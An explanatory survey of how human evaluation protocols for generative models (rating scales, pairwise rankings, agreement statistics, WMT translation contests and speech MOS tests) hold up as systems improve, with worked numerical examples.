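# Human evaluation of generative models: how measurement standards hold up as the models change

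## What a human evaluation protocol fixes and what it means for one to last

In human evaluation of generative models, people judge what a model has produced, such as a translation, a spoken sentence, an image or a chat answer. These people, called raters, may be crowd workers on a task website, professionals in the field or ordinary users. A protocol is the full set of rules for the evaluation: what raters see, which question they answer, what scale they use, and how the evaluator combines their answers into a result. Researchers in machine translation and speech were already running such evaluations in the 1990s, but the systems have changed a great deal since, and a protocol that once separated good systems from bad ones may no longer do so.

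### Why evaluators still ask people

Automatic scoring costs far less than human evaluation. Older metrics such as BLEU (2002) count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference, which is an output a person wrote for the same input. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, note that these metrics at first agreed well with human judgement. The agreement broke down as developers began to optimise for the metrics and as models grew stronger. A strong system can produce a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference.

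Newer metrics have the optimisation problem too. The organisers of WMT, a yearly machine translation conference and contest, released an early automatic ranking of the 2025 entries. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that generate many candidate translations and use a quality metric to pick one. The official ranking would come from human evaluation, which they called more reliable.

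Since 2023 many researchers have instead prompted a language model to do the grading. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share using a language model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Papers with a model judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human raters, so model judges are not simply replacing them. But of the 679 papers that used a model judge, only 254 reported checking it against people. Agreement with people is the usual evidence that an automatic judge works, so a fault in the human protocol carries over to the judge. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem and conclude that human procedures need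 strengthening first.

### The parts of a protocol

Suppose a company wants to compare two chatbots by having people judge their answers to the same five questions. It has to settle seven things before rating starts: the inputs, the outputs, the raters, the criterion, the scale, the context shown to raters, and the method for combining the ratings.

The inputs are the five questions. If all five are easy, both chatbots answer them perfectly and the company learns nothing about which is better. If they are very different from the questions customers ask, the result may not hold for customers. The protocol also needs a rule for choosing outputs, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The evaluator might take the first answer or sample several, and might also include a human expert's answer, unlabeled, for comparison.

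A protocol also fixes who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured the effect of that choice in a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models, where two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two crowd workers agreed with each other, and so did the two experts, on 2,885 pairs, but the groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those pairs. Both groups' judgments still produced the same ranking of the six models. Jha attributes much of that stability to the small number of models, and estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching raters would change the rank of at least one model with probability 0.86.

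The criterion is the quality that raters judge. Correctness and readability are different criteria, but raters sometimes confuse them. Elangovan and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to believe statements that are easy to read. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine had used a scale of overall impressions to measure the factual correctness and completeness of model answers. They recommend splitting an answer into single facts and having raters check each one.

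A scale can be a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers, with or without the option of a tie. The context is everything else the rater sees, including the user's question, any earlier conversation, a reference answer, the other chatbot's answer, and perhaps other raters' scores. It also includes the order in which answers appear. If one chatbot's answer always appears first, the first impression may influence the whole comparison, so evaluators shuffle the order.

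Aggregation combines single judgements into a verdict on the two chatbots, using an average, a majority vote or a share of wins. Khashabi and colleagues tested several such choices on one question-answering model, with three raters judging each of 360 answers on three different weekdays. Yes-or-no and five-point scales gave similar results, and so did averages and majority votes. The largest difference came from collecting one judgement per answer, which gave steadier scores than collecting three per answer on a third as many answers. But seemingly minor rules can also matter. In Jha's full dataset, the share of pairs on which experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending only on the rule for breaking ties within each group.

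### Absolute rating and comparative judgement

In an absolute rating, a rater scores one output on a fixed scale. In a comparative judgement, a rater looks at two or more outputs for the same input and chooses one or ranks them. The example below shows what one rater might return for the two chatbots under each format, with ratings from 1 to 5.

| Question | Rating of A | Rating of B | Preferred side by side |
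|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | B |
| Result | mean 3.8 | mean 4.0 | A wins 4 of 5 |

B has the higher average rating, but A has more wins. A gave a dangerous answer to question 5, which might be about combining two medicines, and a count of wins includes that as one loss like any other. On questions 2 and 4, the ratings don't reflect a difference that the rater could see with both answers on the screen. Which result the company should believe depends on what the chatbot is for.

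Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that people may reject a system that wins most comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically, but they mainly criticize the use of average ratings. An average only makes sense if the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much to the rater as the step from 4 to 5, and even then rounding can reverse the order. If a rater rounds up to the next whole point, two answers worth 4.0 each receive 4 and 4, while two answers worth 3.1 and 4.1 receive 4 and 5. The second pair averages 4.5 against 4.0, although its true average is only 3.6. They propose asking raters to read a sample from both systems and then estimate how often they would prefer one to the other. In a test on stories by people and by GPT-3 models of several sizes, this method recovered all five expected preferences, such as larger models over smaller ones,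 while five-point ratings recovered two.

The two formats also give different results in practice. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) independently collected human ratings and human choices for 500 pairs of chatbot answers, then converted the ratings into choices. The converted ratings matched the direct choices (first answer, second answer or equal) on only 40.6% of pairs. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, and it was concentrated where the answers were close in quality. But the format also affected a comparison of two versions of a small chat model, one guided by ratings data and the other by rankings data. In side-by-side comparisons against a common opponent, the ratings version won 39.2% and the rankings version won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings version led by less than a point, which is too small to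 count as a difference on 553 test questions.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because the same experts used both formats. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. Their rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But comparisons alone gave no common scale. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, explains the risk: a poor method will beat a very poor one by a wide margin, so a wide margin doesn't show that a method is good.

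### Agreement, and what it leaves open

Agreement is how closely two raters, or one rater on two occasions, judge the same output. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching verdicts, but raters who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient from 1960 for two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater gave each verdict at the same overall rate but chose independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

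Suppose the first rater prefers chatbot A on questions 1 to 4 and B on question 5. The second rater prefers A on questions 1 to 3 and B on questions 4 and 5. They match on four questions of five, so pₒ = 0.80. The first rater picks A 80% of the time and the second 60%, so by chance both would pick A with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and both would pick B with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. That makes pₑ = 0.56, and κ = 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55. The same formula gives only about 0.11 for the 500 pairs of Bansal and colleagues, with the two formats in place of the two raters.

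A third rater who picks A every time would also match the first on four questions of five, but pₑ would then be 0.80 and kappa exactly zero. When one verdict dominates, a few disagreements over rare cases can lower kappa sharply while the percentage barely changes. Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report plain percentages alongside such coefficients and to interpret both in light of the task. This advice matters more as systems improve, because verdicts will be lopsided when nearly every answer is good.

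A high kappa doesn't show what the raters are agreeing about. Two raters who both favour longer answers will agree closely on which answer is "correct". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes its terms for this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated and validity is whether it captures the intended quality.

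Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that raters can agree within each of two groups while the groups' average scores are almost uncorrelated. The data come from SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, using the same written instructions. One crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the experts also agreed with one another. But the correlation between the two groups' averages was between 0.006 and 0.072, so the groups cannot both have been measuring coherence. Narayanan does not claim to know which group was right, and the groups differed in more than expertise, because the experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones.

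### Four senses in which a protocol can last

In the simplest sense, a protocol lasts if it is repeatable, meaning that running it again on the same outputs gives the same result. The question-answering test by Khashabi and colleagues produced broadly stable scores across three days. Individual raters are less consistent. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same items again after a short interval, and other work in which middling scores shifted more than extreme ones.

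A protocol can also last by continuing to tell the best systems apart, an ability that may be called discrimination. It loses this ability when scores bunch at the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. If the successors of chatbots A and B both score 5 on all five questions, the protocol is still perfectly repeatable but no longer useful. There were signs of this years ago, when Bansal and colleagues' human raters gave 7 out of 7 to a large share of answers from a model that was small even in 2023. However, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that many model comparisons collect too few judgements to detect the improvements at stake, so an inconclusive result often reflects a small sample rather than equal systems. More judgements would help in that case, but a ceiling effect requires harder questions or a finer scale.

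The SummEval crowd workers gave repeatable scores that failed to distinguish between systems. Narayanan puts the reliability of their averaged scores at about 0.83, which suggests that a second panel of similar workers would give much the same scores. But which system wrote a summary explained only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variation in the crowd's scores, about what random shuffling would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts' scores. The crowd's scores varied with the source article instead, so an evaluator who checked only for consistency would have approved a panel that could not rank the 16 systems.

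Scores must also be comparable across years. If one chatbot beat a rival in 80% of comparisons in 2024, that result alone does not show how it compares with a 2026 chatbot that never faced the same rival. Khashabi and colleagues chose absolute scores for their platform so that a new model could be compared with every earlier one. Absolute scores can still shift in meaning, because raters who have grown used to better chatbots may give a 3 to an answer that once earned a 4. Linking puts scores from two years or two protocols on one scale by having raters judge some of the same outputs in both; machine translation before 2017 provides an example. Zhao and colleagues used a related method within a single study. They treated paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as fixed points and fitted the comparisons around them. Two different methods of calculating the scores then differed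 by 0.157 points on average on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points.

Finally, a protocol stays relevant only if its criterion keeps matching what users need. Yang and colleagues found that researchers on dialogue systems now ask about fluency much less often, probably because nearly all current models write fluently. In summarisation, omissions and factual accuracy have become more common criteria. Raters may also revise their own criteria as they read and grade, which researchers call criteria drift. People may also like something that serves them less well. Elangovan and colleagues recall an old experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Similarly, a company could run a repeatable, finely graded and comparable test of how much its staff like a chatbot's email drafts,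 and still not know whether the drafts save them any time.

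## Machine translation to 2017: from rating scales to rankings and back

WMT, the yearly machine translation contest, has the longest public record of evaluators revising a human protocol. Each year the organisers release a set of texts, in later years mostly news articles, and research groups submit their systems' translations. People then judge a sample of the output. A forerunner in 2005 scored entries only with BLEU, the word-overlap metric, and the first WMT in 2006 added a limited human evaluation. In 2007 more than 100 people spent 330 hours judging, and the organisers made the human judgments the main result. This choice affected how systems ranked. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reported that entries from the company SYSTRAN took 32% of the first places in the human evaluation but only 2% in the automatic one. By 2017 WMT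 had changed its official protocol twice, from rating scales to rankings and then to a new kind of rating.

### Adequacy and fluency on five points

The early contests used two criteria from the 1990s. The US government already had guidelines for grading human translators, and its defence research agency, DARPA, borrowed from them to assess three translation systems that it was funding, as Graham, Baldwin and colleagues recounted in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (2012). Adequacy is how much of the meaning survives in the output, which raters usually judge against a reference translation. Fluency is how well the output reads in the target language. By 2005 each criterion had five labelled points:

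| Score | Adequacy: how much of the meaning is there | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Separate scales for adequacy and fluency allow for a translation that is complete but clumsy, or smooth but wrong. Callison-Burch and colleagues used the 2007 contest to test how consistently people could apply the two scales. Raters saw up to five systems' translations of a sentence on one screen, along with the source and a reference. On some screens, they scored each translation for adequacy and fluency. On others, they ranked the whole sentences from best to worst, or ranked only the translations of one highlighted phrase. Raters saw a tenth of the items a second time, and 40% of the items came from a pool that all raters shared.

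| Task | Kappa, two raters | Kappa, same rater twice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.25 | 0.54 | 26 seconds for both scores |
| Adequacy score | 0.23 | 0.47 | (included above) |
| Ranking sentences | 0.37 | 0.62 | 20 seconds |
| Ranking phrases | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11 seconds |

Two raters gave the same adequacy score only 38% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing among five options. This was partly because the instructions did not explain how to measure "much" of a meaning, or how many grammatical errors separate "good" from "non-native" English. Many raters made up their own rules, and others used the scores only to rank the translations on the screen. Fluency and adequacy scores were also so closely correlated that Callison-Burch and colleagues doubted whether people could tell the two apart. They recommended replacing both scales with rankings, which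 were faster and more consistent.

Graham and colleagues later questioned that reasoning. The new protocol had replaced two questions with one and scores with ranks at the same time, so nobody could tell which change had improved agreement. They also did not accept that the correlation between the two scales was a fault, since a garbled sentence usually loses some of its meaning too. Raters had also given both scores in one sitting with the reference in view, which may have made the scores more alike.

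### Ranking five translations at a time

WMT dropped the five-point scales after 2007 and had people rank whole sentences every year until 2016. Phrase ranking lasted only until 2008. A rater saw five outputs for one source sentence and ordered them, with ties allowed. If the order was C, A, B, D, E, the organisers turned it into ten pairwise results: C beats the other four, A beats three, B beats two and D beats E. This discarded the size of the differences, as any count of wins does.

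For several years a system's score was the share of its pairwise comparisons that it won or tied:

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

How ties were counted could change which system ranked higher. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) re-examined the 2010 results for English to Czech. CU-Bojar, a university system, won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons, and the commercial system PC-Trans won or tied 62.1%. If only outright wins count, PC-Trans leads by 49.4% to 45.0%. CU-Bojar tied more often, perhaps because its output looked more like that of other entries. Bojar and colleagues proposed leaving ties out and dividing wins by wins plus losses, which puts both systems at about 57%.

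From 2014, WMT used TrueSkill, a method that Microsoft developed to rate players on its Xbox Live gaming service. TrueSkill estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses against other systems, and a win over a strong system counts for more than one over a weak system. The organisers ran it 1,000 times on random resamples of the judgements and declared systems tied if their likely ranks overlapped.

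At WMT in 2016, 150 raters spent a total of 939 hours on the evaluation. By then many teams were building on the same software, and their systems often produced identical sentences. The organisers therefore showed each distinct output once and credited the result to every system that had produced it. This raised the number of comparisons from about 325,000 to 569,287, according to Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*.

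### Complaints about the rankings

The gain in agreement did not last. Graham and colleagues listed kappas between raters of 0.44 in 2010, 0.38 in 2011 and 0.28 in 2012. The 2012 figure was no better than the old scales had achieved when Callison-Burch and colleagues converted the scores into ranks. The 2016 findings give a slightly higher average of 0.33 for 2012, then 0.26 for 2013 and between 0.36 and 0.41 for the next three years, when only researchers did the rating. Raters disagreed partly because some systems were similar in quality. Agreement on Czech to English fell from 0.46 in 2015 to 0.24 in 2016, when the entries included a group of nearly equal systems.

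Long sentences were hard to rank as well. In the 2010 data, raters reached moderate agreement only on sentences of up to about ten words, and the median sentence had 20. One rater twice saw a screen on which two systems had produced the same Czech sentence. The rater ranked the two copies second and fifth the first time, and fifth and fourth the second time.

A system's score also depended on which rivals it was shown with. CU-Tecto, another English-to-Czech entry from 2010, beat CU-Bojar in 45.7% of their 81 direct comparisons and lost in 35.8%, yet its official score was lower, 60.1% against 65.6%. CU-Tecto may have faced stronger rivals in its other comparisons, or 81 comparisons may have been too few. Bojar and colleagues then had six people compare the two systems on the 63 sentences used in those comparisons. CU-Bojar received 125 votes and CU-Tecto 118, while the other 135 verdicts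 were that both were fine or both were wrong. All six people agreed on only 24% of the sentences.

The hardest output to beat was the human reference translation, which WMT hid among the system outputs in 2010 to catch careless raters. For English to Czech, it won or tied 96% of its comparisons. A system compared with the reference more often would therefore lose more often. In the English-to-German results, systems shown alongside the reference more often did tend to score lower (a correlation of −0.43), but across all language pairs the correlation was only about −0.11.

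Better sampling could have reduced these problems, but rankings still would not have measured progress. If every system improved by the same amount between two contests, each system's share of wins would stay the same. In 2012 Graham and colleagues asked whether anyone was collecting data that would show, ten years later, that translation had improved. They pointed to search engine research, where a study of a decade of published results had raised serious doubt that the reported gains added up to lasting improvement.

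### Direct assessment: one output and a slider

Their alternative, which became known as direct assessment, returned to absolute ratings but changed nearly everything else about the old scales. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which a rater sees one output at a time, a practice WMT later reversed. For adequacy, the output appears in black below a reference translation in gray, and the rater moves a slider to show how far they agree that "the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text". The slider records a value from 0 to 100 but displays no numbers. For fluency, in a separate session, the rater sees only the output and judges whether it is fluent in the target language.

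Removing labels such as "good" and "non-native" avoids disputes over what they mean. Without the source text, raters need only one language, so evaluators can recruit crowd workers instead of bilingual researchers. But raters can then judge a translation only against the reference, which may be wrong. Bojar and colleagues had already found a Czech reference in which an organisation "was awarded" a tunnel, although in the English source the organisation awarded it. Two systems translated the source correctly. Three of six raters accepted both translations because they matched the source, and the other three rejected both because they did not match the reference. Raters using direct assessment could not have checked the source.

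The researchers also had to check the crowd workers' scoring. Each task contained 100 translations: 70 ordinary outputs, 10 deliberately damaged copies of some of them, 10 exact repeats and 10 human references. For the adequacy test, the researchers damaged a translation by deleting a run of words, four from a sentence of 9 to 15 words and about a fifth of any sentence over 20. For the fluency test, they inserted copies of two of its words at random places. At least 40 other items separated each original from its damaged copy. The researchers then tested whether each worker had scored the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals (p < 0.05) and discarded all the work of anyone who had not.

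A task took 20 to 30 minutes at the average pace and paid between 50 cents and a dollar. On adequacy, 283 of 542 workers passed the test, and on fluency, 321 of 557 did. Among those who passed, all but one of the adequacy workers and all but seven of the fluency workers gave repeated items about the same average score as before. The test is good at removing people who click at random or give everything a high score. It does not show that the remaining workers judge as professionals would, because it does not compare them with experts. Experts' marking of individual errors later became a rival standard.

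### Strict and lenient raters

Careful raters still use a slider differently. One may rarely go above 70 while another rarely goes below. Direct assessment corrects for this by standardising each score against the same rater's other scores:

z = (x − rater mean) / rater standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rater's scores spread around their average. Suppose a strict rater averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and a lenient one averages 75 with a standard deviation of 10. A 70 from the strict rater and an 85 from the lenient one both become z = +1, one standard deviation above that rater's average. A system's final score is the average z of its translations.

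The correction works within one contest, but it removes the information needed to compare one contest with another. In the invented example below, a rater whose standards don't change scores three systems in one contest and three better systems in a later one.

| System | Contest | Raw score | z within its contest | z over both contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 40 | −1.22 | −1.55 |
| B | First | 50 | 0 | −0.77 |
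| C | First | 60 | +1.22 | 0 |
| D | Later | 60 | −1.22 | 0 |
| E | Later | 70 | 0 | +0.77 |
| F | Later | 80 | +1.22 | +1.55 |

The average score rose by 20 points from one contest to the next, but both contests have the same set of z scores. C and D are equally good, yet C ranks first in its contest and D ranks last in the other. The last column shows the improvement because it uses one mean and one standard deviation for all six systems.

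The same thing can happen between languages. In a 2016 trial of direct assessment at WMT, the best Romanian-to-English system had an average raw adequacy score of 73.9, and the best Turkish-to-English system had 57.1. Their z scores were 0.129 and 0.163, so the Turkish system looks slightly better on z scores alone.

Raw scores are not a safe substitute across years, because both the raters and the difficulty of the texts may have changed.

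### Measuring progress from 2007 to 2012

Graham and colleagues dealt with changing raters by having one group rate old and new systems together. They took the best system from WMT 2007 and the best from WMT 2012 in each of seven translation directions: German, French and Spanish into and out of English, and Czech into English. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, scored the outputs, which were randomly mixed. Nearly a thousand people gave more than 220,000 ratings, about 140,000 of them from workers who passed the quality test.

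One problem remained. The 2007 system had translated the 2007 texts and the 2012 system the 2012 texts, which might not be equally difficult. The researchers therefore had one current system translate both sets and took the difference between its two scores as the difference in difficulty:

gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (current system on 2007 texts − current system on 2012 texts)

For adequacy, averaged over the seven directions, this gives a gain of (56.0 − 54.0) + (65.0 − 56.7) = 10.3 points. For fluency, the gain is 4.5 + 5.9 = 10.4 points. The z scores also rose by about a third of a standard deviation, because here each rater's mean and spread were calculated from both years' scores.

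Most of the adequacy gain, 8.3 of 10.3 points, comes from the correction for difficulty. In Spanish to English, the best system's raw adequacy score fell from 59.0 to 55.7, and the correction of 11.1 points turns that drop into a gain of 7.8. Czech to English improved most, by 22.1 points in fluency and 20.6 in adequacy, from a low starting point. English to German gained 2.9 points in adequacy and nothing in fluency.

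The correction assumes that the newer texts were harder for the current system for the same reasons, and by the same amount, as for the competing systems. This may not hold, because the 2007 texts and their references had been public for years and could have been in the current system's training data. Its BLEU score for Czech to English was 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts. Graham and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the newer texts were harder, but prior exposure to the older texts would produce the same pattern and inflate the estimated progress. The best systems likely did improve, since their average raw scores rose on texts that were probably no easier, but the ten-point figure is much less certain.

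Few people have repeated the exercise. Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024), in *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, note that researchers usually compare systems from a single contest and name the 2014 study as an exception. Their dataset holds Google Translate's output from 2018 to 2024, but they assumed that the translations had improved instead of asking raters.

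### A worked example of linking

Linking costs less than rating every old system again each year, because raters rescore only a few of them. Suppose three systems received adequacy scores in 2012. In 2016, a new group of raters scores those systems' stored outputs, mixed with translations of the same texts by two new systems.

| System | Raw score in 2012 | Raw score in 2016 | 2016 score on the 2012 scale |
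|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Old 2 | 50 | 38 | 50 |
| Old 3 | 60 | 46 | 60 |
| New 1 | – | 50 | 65 |
| New 2 | – | 62 | 80 |

The old outputs have not changed, so their lower scores must come from the raters. The 2016 group is stricter, with an average of 38 for the old systems instead of 50. It also uses less of the scale, placing neighbouring systems 8 points apart where the 2012 group placed them 10 apart. The conversion corrects for both differences:

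score on the 2012 scale = 50 + (10 / 8) × (2016 score − 38)

New 1 becomes 50 + 1.25 × 12 = 65, and New 2 becomes 50 + 1.25 × 24 = 80. The best system therefore improved by 20 points between the two years, whereas the unlinked scores of 60 and 62 would have suggested little change. New 1 is five points better than Old 3, although its raw score is ten points lower.

The method assumes that the rule relating the two groups' scores for the old systems also holds for the new ones. This can fail if systems begin to make different kinds of mistakes. Raters in 2016 might have marked scrambled word order, which was common in old outputs, more harshly than the 2012 raters did, while judging fluent mistranslations the same way. The new raters would then look stricter in general, and the conversion would give the new systems too much credit. The new scores here are also higher than all three old ones,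 so the rule is applied outside the range where it was checked. Having three old systems instead of one helps a little, because the evaluator could see that no simple conversion fits if, for example, two of their scores had dropped by ten points and the third had risen.

WMT (2017) provides the raw data of every contest from 2007 onward for download, so anyone can try this with real outputs. But new systems would have to translate the old texts, which they may have seen in training.

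### Direct assessment becomes official

At the 2015 contest, WMT's organisers announced a pilot that they called a return to direct evaluation. It ran in 2016 alongside the official ranking and covered translation from six languages into English and from English into Russian. About half of the crowd's work again failed the quality test, leaving 168,000 of the 341,520 adequacy ratings.

The two protocols gave very similar results. Correlations between the systems' scores ranged from 0.92 for Romanian to English to 0.997 for Czech to English. The Czech correlation is still about 0.98 without the weakest system, which could have inflated the figure. The same system came first under both protocols in five of the seven directions, and in the other two the leading systems were statistically tied in the ranking. Raters saw a reference translation under both protocols, though, so a shared preference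 for outputs that resemble the reference would not have lowered the correlations.

Direct assessment also scored fluency and adequacy separately, whereas a single ranking combines them. The University of Edinburgh's neural system for Russian to English, an early example of the technology that soon took over the field, came first of ten systems for fluency but sixth for adequacy, and fifth in the official ranking. Bojar and colleagues advised ordering systems by adequacy and using fluency to break ties, since a translation can be fluent without conveying what the source means.

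In August 2016, Graham (2016) argued in *Direct Assessment* for using the method alone the following year. She cited the high correlations and the time saved. Ranking took about eight hours of work per submitted system, while 500 direct assessments took about two and a half, and she conservatively estimated the saving at half. Crowd workers could also take over the evaluation of all translation into English, but too few were available for most other target languages, so researchers would have to keep rating those themselves. Graham acknowledged that the time comparison was not quite fair, because only the ranking had used the shortcut for identical outputs.

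In 2017, WMT made direct assessment its official human evaluation. Most entries from 2007 to 2015 have only a win rate or a TrueSkill score, neither of which converts to a slider score. The 2016 entries in the seven trial directions have scores under both protocols, and Graham and colleagues had already rated the best systems of 2007 and 2012 with the slider. Machine Translate's online overview, *Human evaluation metrics*, lists raw and standardised averages as the contest's main results from 2017.

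## Speech: the five-point listening score since 1996

Speech synthesis, the conversion of text into spoken audio, has kept its main protocol much longer than machine translation did. Listeners rate one clip at a time on a five-point scale that originated in telephone engineering, and the average is called the mean opinion score (MOS). Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, still describes MOS as the most popular way to evaluate synthetic speech.

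Synthetic voices have changed far more than the scale used to rate them. In 2008 the most natural-sounding systems joined pieces of recorded speech, and they kept that lead for nearly ten years, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). Neural networks that generate the sound then overtook them. By 2021 one neural voice scored about as well as recordings of the person it imitated.

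### From telephone lines to synthetic voices

In 1996 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telephone standards, set out the method in Recommendation P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality*. A listener hears a clip and chooses one of five labels: Excellent (5), Good (4), Fair (3), Poor (2) or Bad (1). The score is the average over all N ratings:

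MOS = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Five listeners who answer Excellent, Good, Good, Good and Fair produce a MOS of 4.0. In *End to End Bangla Speech Synthesis* (2021), 65 native speakers rated ten clips from a new Bengali system and gave it a MOS of 3.79.

The ITU also recommended MOS for synthetic speech (Ferris, 2016, *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis*), but rating a synthetic voice is a different task from rating a telephone line. A telephone line carries a real voice and can only damage it, so listeners judge how much damage they hear. A synthetic voice may have no crackle and still stress the wrong word. Researchers therefore began to ask how natural the voice sounded, a quality that Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014) call "a less defined concept" than intelligibility.

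The wording of the question has varied as well. The Blizzard Challenge, a contest run since 2005, gives every team the same recordings to build a voice from and then plays all the voices in one listening test. In 2021 its listeners rated how natural or unnatural a sentence sounded. In 2023 they rated quality, but the English instructions referred to the quality of "the audio" and the French instructions to the quality of the synthesis. The wording of a question can change the scores, so two tests that use the same five-point scale may not measure the same thing.

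### Listeners stretch the scale

Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the clips, a habit called range-equalising bias. Even if every voice in a test is good, listeners still give some of them low scores.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the effect by repeating a large test with fewer and fewer systems. The original test had 187 systems from more than a decade of research, counting recordings of natural speech as systems. They kept the half with the highest original scores for a new test, then halved the number again for each later test. The last test had 11 systems, five of which were natural speech. Across the new tests, 200 native English speakers each took part in only one test and heard roughly 180 clips.

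| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Clear differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original, top 11 | Largest fall in MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

A clear difference here means a statistically significant one between two systems, out of 55 possible pairs. Listeners gave no 1s to the top 11 systems in the original test, but gave many when they heard only those 11. The system that fell furthest, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, lost 1.28 points, nearly a third of the scale's four-point range. Systems near the bottom of each test generally lost the most, while a few of the best gained slightly. The largest gain was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook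 reader.

The largest fall was about the same size however far the researchers had narrowed the test. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that a system may lose up to about a point whenever it is tested alongside stronger systems. But listeners did not treat the scale as purely relative. Even in the test with 11 systems, they chose high scores more often than low ones, although they had not heard the weaker systems.

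The order of the best systems also changed, as the falling correlations show. The two pairs of systems that had differed clearly in the original test kept their order. The systems that swapped places had scored too closely in that test to tell apart, so the original ranking at the top was probably never reliable.

The growing number of clear differences is harder to interpret, because the smaller of the new tests also collected more ratings per system, which makes small differences easier to detect. Across the new tests, the number of clear differences rises and levels off exactly as the number of ratings does. A better comparison is between the original test and the 46-system test, which collected fewer ratings per system (256 against 304) but found 17 clear differences instead of two. A narrower range therefore probably helps listeners tell good systems apart, though the change of listeners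 may account for some of the improvement.

Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the whole field has been unintentionally narrowing its tests as researchers stop including old systems. Their example is Tacotron 2, a neural system whose developers reported a MOS of 4.53 in 2018. Later studies reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from better competition. Still, the figures show that readers can learn little about a system from its published MOS unless they know what else was in the test.

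### The 2013 voices, rated again

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, tested this directly with voices from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. They took the best entry for each of the older technologies and added four modern systems, then had listeners rate the naturalness of all seven in one large test. *TTSDS* (2024), a paper on automatic speech scoring that reuses the data, identifies the older technologies:

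- unit selection, which joins pieces of recorded speech
- statistical parametric synthesis, in which a statistical model predicts features of the sound and a program called a vocoder turns them into audio
- a hybrid of the two

The modern systems paired neural networks that predict those features with neural vocoders.

The modern voices scored higher than the old ones but below the human voice. The same recordings of the old voices scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi report that the three old systems kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Chance alone would keep three systems in the same order one time in six, so the preserved order is weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

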